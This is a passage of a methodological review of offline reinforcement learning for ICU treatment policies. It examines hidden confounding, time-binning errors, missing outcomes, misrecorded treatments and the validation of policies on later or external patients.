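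In simulations with 25 features, 5,000 records and four decisions, the correction greatly reduced errors at high values of Λ. At Λ = 15, it cut the mean squared error of the estimated worst-case value from 433 to 2.7 and the share of wrong actions from 8.2% to 0.004%. Bruns-Smith and Zhou state that these simulations test how well the algorithm computes the worst case, not whether the sensitivity model describes real confounding.

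They also bound how much value can be lost in the worst case, using a simple model in which the state is one number that changes linearly, with random noise. The bound grows with log Λ. It also grows linearly with the number of decisions if the present state's influence fades over time, quadratically if the influence persists undiminished, and exponentially if each deviation amplifies the next. Strong guarantees are therefore hardest to give for long treatments of unstable patients, even if each decision is only slightly confounded.

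### The sepsis records at Λ = 2

Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied the method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 dose combinations. The reward was +1 for leaving hospital, −1 for death and 0 otherwise, over at most 11 decisions.

Under ordinary fitted Q-iteration, the learned policy had a strongly positive estimated value for most patients, and even the tenth percentile was positive. At Λ = 2, the same policy's average value was slightly negative, and about 1,600 starting states had values of −1 or lower. A policy trained for the worst case did somewhat better. Its average stayed above zero, and many patients had values near +0.5, but the tenth percentile was strongly negative and nearly 1,000 starting states had values of −1 or lower. At Λ = 3, the values were mostly negative.

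The size of the negative tail is uncertain. The lowest possible value is −1, which means certain death. At Λ = 2 the weights never fall below one half, so if some recorded patients in a state survived after the recommended treatments, the true worst-case value for that state must be above −1. Some of the estimates in the tail must therefore be regression errors. The bounds are also looser than necessary when there are more than two actions, because the method allows the worst cases for different treatments to all occur together, which is impossible.

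A negative average means that, in the worst case, expected deaths outnumber expected discharges. Bruns-Smith and Zhou conclude that the policy might do more harm than good, but establishing that it is worse than current care requires comparing it with the clinicians' own results.

The worst-case policy also recommended different treatments. As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, many more patients received no treatment, and the number receiving both fluids and vasopressors grew more than tenfold. The increase in untreated patients fits the pattern in the shock unit, because clinicians often recorded giving no treatment and the weight limits are tighter for common actions. The growth in combined treatment has no such simple explanation. Bruns-Smith and Zhou present the case as a reason for caution about such policies, not as a medical analysis.

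### Choosing Λ

No quantity of records can determine Λ. The shock unit's counts are consistent with Λ = 1, which would mean the chart contains everything that guided the clinicians, and with any larger value. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that Λ differs in this respect from the radius of an uncertainty set for sampling error.

Analysts therefore judge Λ by comparison with factors the hospital did record. They leave one recorded factor out of the model, measure how much it changes the odds of treatment, and ask whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly have more influence. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a study in which smoking has an effective Λ of 1.5. An analyst who believes no hidden factor has twice the explanatory power of smoking might choose Λ = 3. But "twice" could also mean doubling the effect on the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which statisticians usually add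 such effects, which gives Λ = 1.5² = 2.25.

The comparison is itself unreliable when a treatment is rare. Suppose the unit recorded raised lactate at half of the 920 decisions, and at 12 of the 20 where clinicians chose B. Lactate would then have an effective Λ of 1.26, which is enough to reverse the preference for B. But a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur half the time even if lactate had no influence on the choice of drug.

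The method also assumes that unrecorded factors resemble recorded ones, which is more plausible when the chart is detailed. Bruns-Smith and Zhou argue that recorded vital signs explain most treatment decisions in electronic health records, and that factors such as the patient's manner matter less. An analyst can avoid defending a single Λ by reporting the value at which the recommendation changes (1.24 in the shock unit) and asking clinicians whether they used any unrecorded information of that strength.

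### Unrecorded decisions to stop treatment

Clinicians sometimes clearly know something that the dataset leaves out. When a patient is dying, the family and clinicians may agree on comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. Clinicians then withdraw vasopressors, and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. If the dataset omits the decision, it shows only a very sick patient whose vasopressor dose fell before death.

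A method that imitates clinicians may learn to reduce the dose as patients get worse, while one that estimates values may attribute the deaths to the lower dose and overestimate the benefit of vasopressors.

Comfort care also breaks both assumptions of the previous analysis. The decision usually lasts for the rest of the stay, so it is not a new factor at each review, and its influence is far larger than Λ = 2 allows. If clinicians give vasopressors to half the patients in some state, but to only one in a hundred of those in comfort care, the odds differ by a factor of 99. Where a hospital documents these decisions, the analyst can add them to the state or end the course when they occur. Either is better than using a very large Λ.

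In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, accepted for a November conference, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for the imitation problem in policies learned from MIMIC-III. They altered patients' recorded measurements and compared the policies' responses with sepsis guidelines. One policy, the Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign of worsening shock. A second policy, trained with additional safeguards and adjustments for the clinicians' treatment choices, responded consistently.

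The falling dose fits the comfort-care explanation, but a model that extrapolates badly to extreme lactate values could also produce it. The audit measures agreement with guidelines, so passing it is not evidence that a policy improves on them. It can still catch an error that fitted Q-evaluation would miss, because fitted Q-evaluation takes its outcomes from the same confounded records.

In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) warn that learned policies may reproduce the withdrawal of treatment, citing this audit and an earlier paper by Ji and colleagues.

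### Prognosis inside the reward

An analysis can also mishandle a confounder that the registry records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), an August preprint whose sole author works for a medical AI company, studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The data covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onwards. The policy chose among six treatments in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main reward was based on disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

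With the standard reward, fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policy a value 0.0069 higher than the physicians' (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration raised the difference to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The gain is small, equivalent to about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, but a reader could take the p-value as strong evidence of improvement.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict three-month disability from baseline features and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome, a step called residualisation. The new reward measures whether a patient did better or worse than expected. After Rhee also residualised the deterioration penalty, the difference fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). When the outcome was disability at one year, the difference fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

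When Rhee residualised only the three-month outcome and left the deterioration penalty unchanged, the difference fell to −0.0065, so the policy looked worse than the physicians. Residualising the penalty as well raised the difference to 0.0025. The paper therefore attributes "218.6%" of the total change to the first step, because the drop in that step was more than twice the net drop.

### Why the E-value missed it

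Rhee had also calculated an E-value, a common check for hidden confounding. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed effect. For an observed risk ratio RR, it is RR + √(RR(RR − 1)), so a risk ratio of 2 gives 3.4. Rhee reports an E-value of 18.4 for the apparent gain of 0.0101, which would normally suggest that only an implausibly strong confounder could explain the gain.

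Rhee's explanation is that an E-value concerns factors outside the data, whereas here the distortion came from recorded severity that entered through the reward. A difference in policy value is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. This creates a more basic weakness, because the E-value then depends on how precisely the analyst estimated the gain, and a consistently biased estimate can be very precise. With two other standard errors in the paper, the E-value becomes 36 or 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably overestimates the risk ratio. An E-value calculated this way provides little evidence of resistance to any kind of confounding.

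### What residualisation can prove

In principle, subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's condition at arrival should not change the difference between two policies' values, because both policies start with the same patients and both values therefore shift by the same amount. If the difference does change, something other than this equal shift must have affected the values.

Fitted Q-evaluation may not have fully adjusted for severity. The state in Rhee's model contains 421 features, while the outcome predictor used 743. A feature that is in the registry but not in the state acts as an unmeasured confounder in the evaluation, and subtracting its effect on the outcome would remove much of the bias. Errors in the regression could have a similar effect. Either explanation would make the original gain unreliable.

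Other changes complicate this interpretation. The standard three-month reward included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery, and the residualised version dropped both. The one-year comparison is more convincing because it does not have this problem. Rhee also appears to have trained a new policy for each reward, so the figures may compare different policies.

The predictor may also have removed some of the treatment's real effect. Rhee estimates this loss at no more than 27%, using a calculation based on who received statins and a simulation with known effects. But while the paper describes the predictor's inputs as available at admission, its account of feature selection suggests that they included disability at discharge and length of stay. If so, the predictor would subtract any benefit of acute treatment that was already visible at discharge, and the simulation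 would not detect this loss.

Rhee presents residualisation as a stress test rather than an estimate of a causal effect. It can expose a gain that disappears when the reward accounts for prognosis. It cannot correct for anything missing from the registry, and it cannot prove that the policy has no benefit, since the 95% interval for the final difference runs from −0.002 to +0.007. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning also found no significant reduction in stroke recurrence with any of the treatments it compared, although it too used recorded factors to adjust for differences between patients.

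### Extra information in place of a limit

An analyst can sometimes use additional variables to recover the true effect instead of assuming a Λ. One such variable is an instrument, which influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. Rhee tried each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument. It predicted treatment well, but in 10 of 28 checks, patient characteristics also varied with the prescribing rate. The hospitals therefore differed in other ways that could affect recovery, so Rhee rejected the estimate.

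A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden factor. For example, a nurse's note might be a proxy for a clinician's impression that a patient is improving. Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies from several datasets to learn a policy for a hospital whose patients differ from those in any of those datasets. One dataset might supply a valid instrument and another a useful proxy, even if neither is sufficient alone.

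Their method solves for "bridge functions" of the proxies, which reproduce the average influence of the hidden factor. It constructs confidence sets for the estimated effects and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. For single decisions and simple linear models, they prove that the policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. They extend the method to sequences of decisions with linear models and normally distributed noise.

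Unlike a sensitivity analysis, this approach gives an estimate that converges to the true effect as records accumulate, but it requires stronger assumptions. The analyst must know which parts of the disease process are the same in every dataset, and the proxies must vary enough with the hidden factor to distinguish its effects. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that such conditions on proxies cannot be verified. If the nurses in the shock unit wrote their notes only after the doctor had added B, the notes would partly reflect the treatment, and the method could again converge to a wrong value.

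## Do the guarantees hold when records are turned into states and time steps?

Clinical charts are lists of time-stamped events, such as a blood pressure at 08:30 and a drug at 09:00, but the theorems in the earlier sections apply to a Markov decision process with regular time steps. To build that process from a chart, researchers choose which measurements to include, often group similar patients into clusters, and cut the timeline into windows of equal length, known as bins. The AI Clinician, for example, used 48 variables, 750 clusters and four-hour bins.

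If the state omits something in a patient's history that helps predict what follows, the Markov assumption fails, and the guarantee applies to a process that no patient goes through. This can happen because a factor was never recorded, or because the analyst dropped a charted measurement, averaged it away or assigned it to the wrong time.

### Different patients under one label

Suppose the shock unit's clinicians add drug B at random, so there is no confounding. Half the patients have quickly reversible shock and half have persistent shock, but the model assigns them all the same state, "in shock".

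| Kind of shock | Treatment | Recovered within four hours | Died | Chance of eventual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Reversible | B | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Persistent | A or B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

Under drug A, a persistent case lasts ten decisions on average and a reversible one 3.3, so persistent cases account for three quarters of the recorded decisions. Averaging the rows with those weights gives exactly the unit's estimates, 0.10 and 0.05 for A and 0.15 and 0.05 for B. Under the model, always adding B therefore has a value of 0.75. Its true value is 0.68, the average of 0.96 and 0.40. That is only slightly above the 0.67 for A, because B mostly speeds up the recovery of patients who would have recovered anyway.

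The model's estimate for B is wrong because reversible cases soon leave shock under B and persistent ones remain, while the model uses the same mixture of patients throughout. Its estimate for A is right because nearly all the records come from courses under A, so they contain the mixture that A produces. More records would not correct the model's estimate for B. Importance sampling would avoid the error by keeping each patient's course whole, but it needs patients treated only with B, and the unit has almost none.

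In this example, the analyst could detect the problem by comparing recovery rates over time. Under A, 16% of patients recover in their first four hours of shock and 8% in the first four hours of their second day, while a Markov model with one shock state predicts 10% for both periods. If the chart distinguishes the two kinds of shock, the analyst can give each its own state, although B's 20 decisions would then be split between them, with about five in one state and 15 in the other.

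With dozens of measurements, it is much harder to see what a label has merged. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, which applies offline reinforcement learning to breathless patients, lists choosing a robust state among the field's main difficulties, especially when data are limited. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) use a neural network instead of clusters to condense all of a patient's measurements and treatments so far into 128 numbers. They train it to reproduce the current measurements and predict the next ones, and they assume that the 128 numbers contain everything in the history that matters. Good predictions make this assumption more plausible but do not prove it, because a network can predict heart rate well and still discard a rare sign that determines whether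 the patient survives.

### Measurements on the wrong side of a drug

Binning can also put events in the wrong order, for example in a hypothetical unit where clinicians act as soon as a patient deteriorates instead of every four hours.

| Window | Events | Average blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | Pressure 72 at 05:00 and 68 at 07:00 | 70 |
| 08:00–12:00 | Pressure 52 at 08:30; **drug B at 09:00**; pressure 66 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:30 | 64 |
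| 12:00–16:00 | Pressure 75 at 13:00 and 77 at 15:00 | 76 |

The clinician saw a pressure of 52 and gave B, and the pressure rose to 74. The common way to prepare such data is to pair the treatment in each window with the average of the measurements from the same window. The patient then appears to have received B at a pressure of 64, but two of the three measurements in that average were taken after the drug was given, so the state that supposedly prompted B includes part of its effect. The processed data also contain no use of B at 52, so the coverage figures are wrong too.

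Schulam and Saria (2018) warned in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* that dividing records into regular time steps biases models meant for decisions, and they described this bias as a form of confounding. Most sepsis research still used the AI Clinician's four-hour steps.

In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo found this misalignment in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including some of their own, according to Emory University. In their simulations, policies learned from misaligned data would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states.

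In the simulations, which were based on clinical data, a policy learned from misaligned records left mortality unchanged, while one learned from correctly aligned records lowered it by 8–10%. If this is a relative reduction, a mortality of 20% would fall to about 18%. The comparison is evidence that alignment affects what a learner recommends, but the size of the benefit depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces sepsis.

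They correct this by shifting the treatments one step, so that each state is paired with the treatment in the next window. The state then cannot include measurements taken after that treatment. Sun and Tang prepare their data this way.

For the patient above, however, the correction creates a different error. It pairs B with the average from 04:00 to 08:00.

| Pairing | Pressure when B was given | Pressure afterwards |
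|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 52 | 74 |
| State and treatment from the same window | 64 | 76 |
| State from the preceding window | 70 | 64 |

The fall to 52 that made the clinician act is now part of the outcome, so B appears to lower blood pressure.

### Insulin records and a simulated trial

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, counted such reversals in MIMIC-IV, a successor to the MIMIC-III database. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients receiving continuous insulin, which lowers blood glucose, they found about 41,400 cases in which a high glucose reading came before an increase in insulin or a low reading came before a reduction. When both events fell in the same bin, the corrected alignment reversed their order, so a high reading appeared to result from the extra insulin that followed it.

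This happened to more than 70% of the pairs even with one-hour bins, and more often with wider bins, because clinicians responded quickly, a median of 14 minutes after a high reading. If bins of width w start at arbitrary times, two events d minutes apart fall in the same bin with probability 1 − d/w. For a 14-minute delay, that probability is 77% with one-hour bins and 94% with four-hour bins.

Averaging lost further information. A dangerously low reading of 3 mmol/L and a high one of 12 average to 7.5, which is normal. Bins also merged separate dose changes into one apparent decision.

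To measure the effect on learned policies, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for testing automated insulin delivery. They trained policies on 18 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes and tested them on six others. A separately trained program acted as a competent clinician and changed the insulin dose at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They made several datasets from its 10 million recorded steps. One kept the original decision times, one treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and the others used two-hour or four-hour bins with the corrected alignment.

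Two standard offline methods, implicit and conservative Q-learning, clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from the original times. With four-hour bins, these methods and a simple imitation method all did worse than the clinician, and their scores were up to 60% lower than with the original times. Two-hour bins lowered scores less, but no policy learned from binned data outperformed the clinician.

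The ten-minute dataset has no reversals, yet policies trained on it also did worse than those trained on the original times. Only one method improved modestly on the clinician. A policy trained this way chooses each dose as if it could be corrected ten minutes later, which is dangerous if the dose continues for two hours.

These results cast doubt on whether the corrected alignment is a complete solution, but they do not show that it is worse than the common one, because Frost and colleagues never tested bins that pair measurements and treatment from the same window. Which error is worse probably depends on how quickly clinicians respond. When they act on a measurement hours later, the measurement usually falls in an earlier bin and the correction works well, but when they act within minutes, the correction usually fails.

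The trial was also a severe test, because the simulated clinician made a decision every 65 minutes on average and a four-hour bin merged nearly four of them. The policies learned from four-hour steps but then had to make decisions at intervals of two hours or less, so part of their loss may come from the change of timing rather than from reversed events. Frost and colleagues add that their patients had only a few measurements, which may have made averaging more harmful than it would be with a full intensive-care chart. The decision times also did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians return sooner to someone who is deteriorating.

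They instead prefer a semi-Markov decision process, which Fatemi, Wu and colleagues had proposed for clinical decisions at irregular times in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022). Each record includes the next state and how long the treatment lasted, Δt. In a backup, the learner adds up the rewards during that time and discounts the next state's value by γ^Δt instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 per ten-minute step, the next state's value is multiplied by 0.99 after ten minutes and by 0.89 after two hours. This keeps events in order without bins, but the model must now cover the timing of decisions as well as their results.

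### Would shorter steps be enough?

Shorter time steps leave less time for events to be averaged or reversed. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays with sepsis in MIMIC-III. For each step size, they learned policies restricted to treatments that clinicians sometimes chose, then tested every policy on records divided at all four step sizes.

| Step | Error in predicting the next measurements | Effective sample size of the selected policy |
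|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.23 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 0.27 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 0.40 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 0.44 | 306 |

Predictions were more accurate with shorter steps, although predicting one hour ahead is also easier than predicting eight. The last column, which covers policies tested at the step size they learned from, shows the drawback of shorter steps. A three-day stay has 72 decisions with one-hour steps instead of 18 with four-hour steps, so a policy has more chances to depart from what clinicians did. With one-hour steps, the roughly 2,760 test patients provided only as much information as 48.

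Sun and Tang give only weak evidence for their conclusion that the policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable. Survival scores 100, and the clinicians averaged 94.1 on hourly test records. On the same records, the policies learned with one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3, and all their 95% intervals overlapped. The four-hour policy's score had an effective sample size of only 26. On four-hour records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. The pattern changed again when Sun and Tang used a neural network to estimate the clinicians' behaviour during learning.

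The test also cannot measure any benefit from an hourly policy reacting sooner if the test records have four-hour steps. Those records omit the patient's state between steps, so Sun and Tang had to assume that the policy repeated its first recommendation for the whole four hours. They also kept only stays long enough to appear at every step size, which may have made the patients less typical.

### Outcomes missing because of what they were

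Even with correct timing, some outcomes are never recorded. Suppose half the patients who leave a hospital are doing well a month later, and 90% of them return a questionnaire, but only 45% of the others do. Two thirds of the returned questionnaires will report a good outcome, and surveying more patients will not change that proportion. Statisticians call such outcomes missing not at random.

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the patient's next recorded state to correct the bias. Suppose every patient also has a later blood test. Among those who returned the questionnaire, the test was normal for 80% of the patients doing well and 30% of the others. If replying depended only on how patients were doing, the same percentages hold for those who did not reply. The analyst can then score a normal test as 1.4 and an abnormal one as −0.6.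 The average score is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for patients doing well, and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 for the others. Filling in the missing outcomes with these scores brings the overall average to 0.50, the true value.

In general, the method looks for a function b of the state, action and next state that satisfies

E[b(s, a, s′) | r, s, a] = r,

learns it from patients whose rewards are known, and uses it for the rest inside fitted Q-evaluation. It works only if the next state carries enough information about the missing outcome. If the blood test were normal for 55% of patients doing well and 50% of the others, the scores would be 10 and −10, and a sampling error in the proportion of normal tests would have ten times as much effect. The method also fails if an abnormal test itself prompts the hospital to chase up the questionnaire.

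Wei and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the number of patients grows. Their proof applies only if the policy stays within a limit on how much more often it chooses a treatment than clinicians did. This limit tightens at later decisions, until the policy and the clinicians must nearly agree. A policy of always adding B in the shock unit would not qualify, because it uses B 46 times as often as clinicians did at every decision.

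In simulations with 20% to 80% of rewards missing, the error of ordinary fitted Q-evaluation stayed fixed as the number of patients grew, while the new method's error continued to fall. A further test used 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with improvement in the SOFA score for organ failure as the reward. All the rewards were known, so some were removed by a rule that depended on the reward's value. The new method's estimates stayed close to those from the complete data, even with 80% of rewards missing.

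This test is easy, however, because the patient's state includes the SOFA score, so an analyst may be able to recover a missing reward by subtracting one score from the next. Missing answers to a month-old questionnaire could not be recovered this way. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that unrecorded factors could influence which outcomes go missing, which their method does not allow for.

### Treatments that the chart gets wrong

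The recorded treatment may also differ from the one the patient received. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) list causes including late charting, coding mistakes and orders that staff never carried out.

A small error rate can badly distort the data on a rare treatment. If the shock unit's chart wrongly lists B at 1% of the decisions where the patient received only A, about nine of the 20 recorded uses of B never happened. Those nine patients would recover at A's rate of 0.10, so the other 11 must have recovered at a rate of about 0.19 to produce the recorded 0.15. Random errors like these make two treatments look more alike than they are. If staff make more mistakes when patients are very ill, the errors can bias the comparison in either direction.

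Bian and colleagues use the patient's next state as evidence of which treatment the patient received. In the example, 55% of the recorded uses of B are genuine. If the patient then recovers, the probability that the record is genuine rises to 70%, because recovery is more likely with B. The next state would not help if A and B had the same effects. Their algorithm alternates between estimating these probabilities and using them as weights to re-estimate the effects of each treatment.

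Five standard estimators gave biased values in each of three simulations with 5% to 30% of treatments misrecorded. In two of the simulations, the bias grew with the error rate. The new method's 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 98% of runs.

On 500 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, the correction changed the conclusion. Bian and colleagues compared always giving intravenous fluids, never giving them, and giving them only when the SOFA score was at least 3. They measured each policy by its discounted total SOFA score, where lower is better. A standard doubly robust estimator gave scores of 66.3, 67.2 and 66.9 respectively, with overlapping intervals. The corrected scores were 62.1, 68.6 and 65.9, and the interval for always giving fluids no longer overlapped with the other two.

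Nobody knows which treatment entries in these records are wrong, so the corrected ranking cannot be checked. The method assumes that the chart entry, the reward and the next state are independent given the state and the true treatment. That is doubtful in sepsis, because the SOFA score and the next measurements reflect the same underlying illness. The assumption would also fail if a nurse forgot to chart a drug during a resuscitation, because the entry would then depend on the outcome. The algorithm could then misclassify differences in severity as differences in treatment.

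### Why a held-out test can miss all of this

Researchers usually reserve some patients for testing, but they process those patients' records in the same way as the rest. The processed records have transition probabilities P_f, where f is the processing, and the training and test records are both samples from P_f. A larger test set therefore gives a more precise estimate of V(π; P_f), but the hospital needs V(π; P), the policy's value under the probabilities that govern real patients.

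In the timeline above, the corrected alignment makes B appear to lower blood pressure. It would do the same for a test patient with the same history, so the test would support the same wrong conclusion. Test patients who are doing badly also fail to return questionnaires, and test charts contain the same kinds of mistaken entries.

Frost and colleagues could measure the resulting error because the simulator let them run each policy. They applied fitted Q-evaluation to datasets prepared the same way as the training data and compared the estimates with what the policies achieved. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the original times and the ten-minute steps, but 1.5 to 3 times too high for the binned data. The worst policies thus received some of the most inflated estimates, and a hospital that had only the processed records would have had no warning of the error.

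The same problem affects claims based on real patients. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) filled in missing measurements from similar patients, clustered the results into states, and reported better recovery under the learned policy than under the clinicians. A comparison within those processed records cannot show whether the advantage would exist outside them.

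An analyst can find some of these errors in the original chart by sampling decisions, listing what the clinician could have known at that minute, and checking whether the processed state includes anything later or omits the reading that prompted the treatment. The analyst can also use infusion-pump logs to check whether a patient received the charted dose, and phone people who did not return a questionnaire to learn how they differ from those who did. If these checks find a problem, the analyst has to rebuild the dataset and relearn the policy, because a new test on the old dataset would reproduce the error.

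## How have such policies done on new patients?

Errors in preparing the records also affect the test set, so the most direct check on a policy is to use it to guide the treatment of new patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published from 2016 to 2026 and found that only three tested their policies prospectively on people. Forty-five relied on historical records alone, and two used simulated patients.

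Analysts can test a policy on historical records that weren't used to learn it, using patients from later years or other hospitals. But they still have to estimate the policy's value from treatments that clinicians chose.

### Later patients at the same hospital

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) test a policy that recommends each morning whether to give a patient a loop diuretic that day. Loop diuretics make the body excrete salt and water, and doctors use them when fluid in the lungs causes breathlessness. The researchers trained the policy on 29,765 admissions to Michigan Medicine from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 admissions from 2019. All the patients were adults who needed extra oxygen within a day of arriving.

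The policy stays close to existing practice. It sorts patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, where the estimated outcome hardly depends on the choice of treatment, it leaves the decision to clinicians. In another 22, it recommends what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two, it always recommends a diuretic, although clinicians gave one only about a third of the time.

Lee, Tang and colleagues estimate, using weighted importance sampling, that the policy would have reduced mortality in 2019 from 6.2% to 5.7%. Their p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and the 95% interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, includes zero. For the 2,152 admissions that passed through either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality falls from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points. The estimates amount to about 35 fewer deaths in the whole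 test set and 34 in the smaller group, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from patients who reached either state.

The estimates rest on far more information than those for most sepsis policies. The effective sample size is 3,168 for the whole test set and 550 for the smaller group, whereas only 25 patients matched the learned policy in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis test. The effective sample sizes are larger because the policy defers to clinicians. Without deferral, no candidate policy reached an effective sample size of a tenth of the validation set.

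One of the study's checks is weaker than it looks. Lee, Tang and colleagues estimated mortality under the clinicians' own policy at 6.2%, the same as the true figure, and they take this as a sign that their states capture how clinicians behave. But the estimate has an effective sample size of 6,805, the full number of admissions, so every admission had the same weight and the estimate is just the observed death rate.

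The results also depended on how the researchers divided the development data. When they used a single division and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than under the clinicians. The full method averages over ten divisions and tries many state definitions. Its reported worst case is 5.7%, but it produced only one final policy, so comparing that figure with the worst of several policies favours the full method.

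Testing on a later year shows whether a pattern persists. Mortality rose from 5.2% in the development years to 6.2% in 2019, so the test patients differed somewhat from the earlier ones. But the test does not show why patients who received diuretics in the two disputed states did better. Patients in these states were older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may have made clinicians hesitate to give diuretics. If clinicians gave them mainly to patients who seemed strong enough to tolerate them, the treated patients would have done better in 2019 as well, even if the drugs had no effect. Lee, Tang and colleagues suggest that patients in these states could benefit because they had high levels of BNP, a hormone that indicates fluid overload. In the larger state, though, the average level was 406, compared with 397 among patients generally.

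### Other hospitals

Testing a policy at other hospitals can show whether it depends on one institution's habits. The largest such test in this report is in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). Doctors first treat the low blood pressure of septic shock with norepinephrine, and the paper's rule determines when, if at all, to add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers trained the rule on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, in one-hour steps over up to five days. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

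In the external records, clinicians started vasopressin in 31% of patients, while the rule would have started it in 87%, and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. The rule scored 31 points higher than the clinicians by weighted importance sampling, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. The score combines survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose, so it cannot be converted into a number of lives saved. Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

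Such an estimate again depends on a small part of the records. A patient's treatment matches the rule throughout only if clinicians started vasopressin in the hour the rule recommended, or if the rule never recommended it and clinicians never started it. Clinicians started the drug in the recommended hour for 338 patients, and the rule never recommended it for another 1,333. At most 1,671 of the 10,217 patients can therefore match.

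A second analysis, which uses more of the data, compares patients hour by hour according to whether their treatment agreed with the rule, after adjusting for recorded differences between them. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

This association was consistent across the three external databases, even though clinical practice varied considerably among them. Clinicians added vasopressin for nearly half of the patients in one database and about a fifth in another. The consistency makes it less likely that one hospital's habits produced the result, but it is much weaker evidence against habits that clinicians share. If a second shock unit also favoured drug B for patients who seemed to be improving, its data would repeat the first unit's error.

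Unrecorded decisions to begin comfort care could bias the vasopressin comparison in this way. The rule may still recommend the drug for a dying patient after clinicians have stopped adding treatments. The comparison then counts the death as one where clinicians departed from the rule, which makes following the rule look better. This would happen in any hospital whose records omit these decisions.

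Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate an E-value of 1.46, which is how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain away the association. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, the E-value is only 1.27. The data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly be that influential.

They also looked for associations that should not exist, such as one between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is compatible with no association, as they report, but also with a spurious one as strong as the main result of 0.81, which is equivalent to 1.23 in the opposite direction.

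The results also depended on the analyst's choices, and were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. A subgroup analysis of an earlier randomised trial offers weak support from outside these records, suggesting that vasopressin may help more in less severe shock (p = 0.10 for the difference between subgroups). Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

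### Simulated patients

An analyst can run a policy in a simulator and count the results, which is how Frost and colleagues showed that estimates from binned insulin records were inflated. Both simulator studies in their review were also about controlling blood glucose.

The relevance of a simulated result to real patients depends on how the simulator was built. In a simulator built from the shock unit's records, always adding B would save 75% of the simulated patients, even if confounding explained B's whole advantage. Such a simulator can test whether an algorithm finds the best policy in a known process, but it reproduces every bias in the records. Frost and colleagues instead used a diabetes simulator that models physiology, with parameters such as each patient's sensitivity to insulin and how quickly the stomach empties. Lee, Tang and colleagues had no reliable simulator for breathless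 patients.

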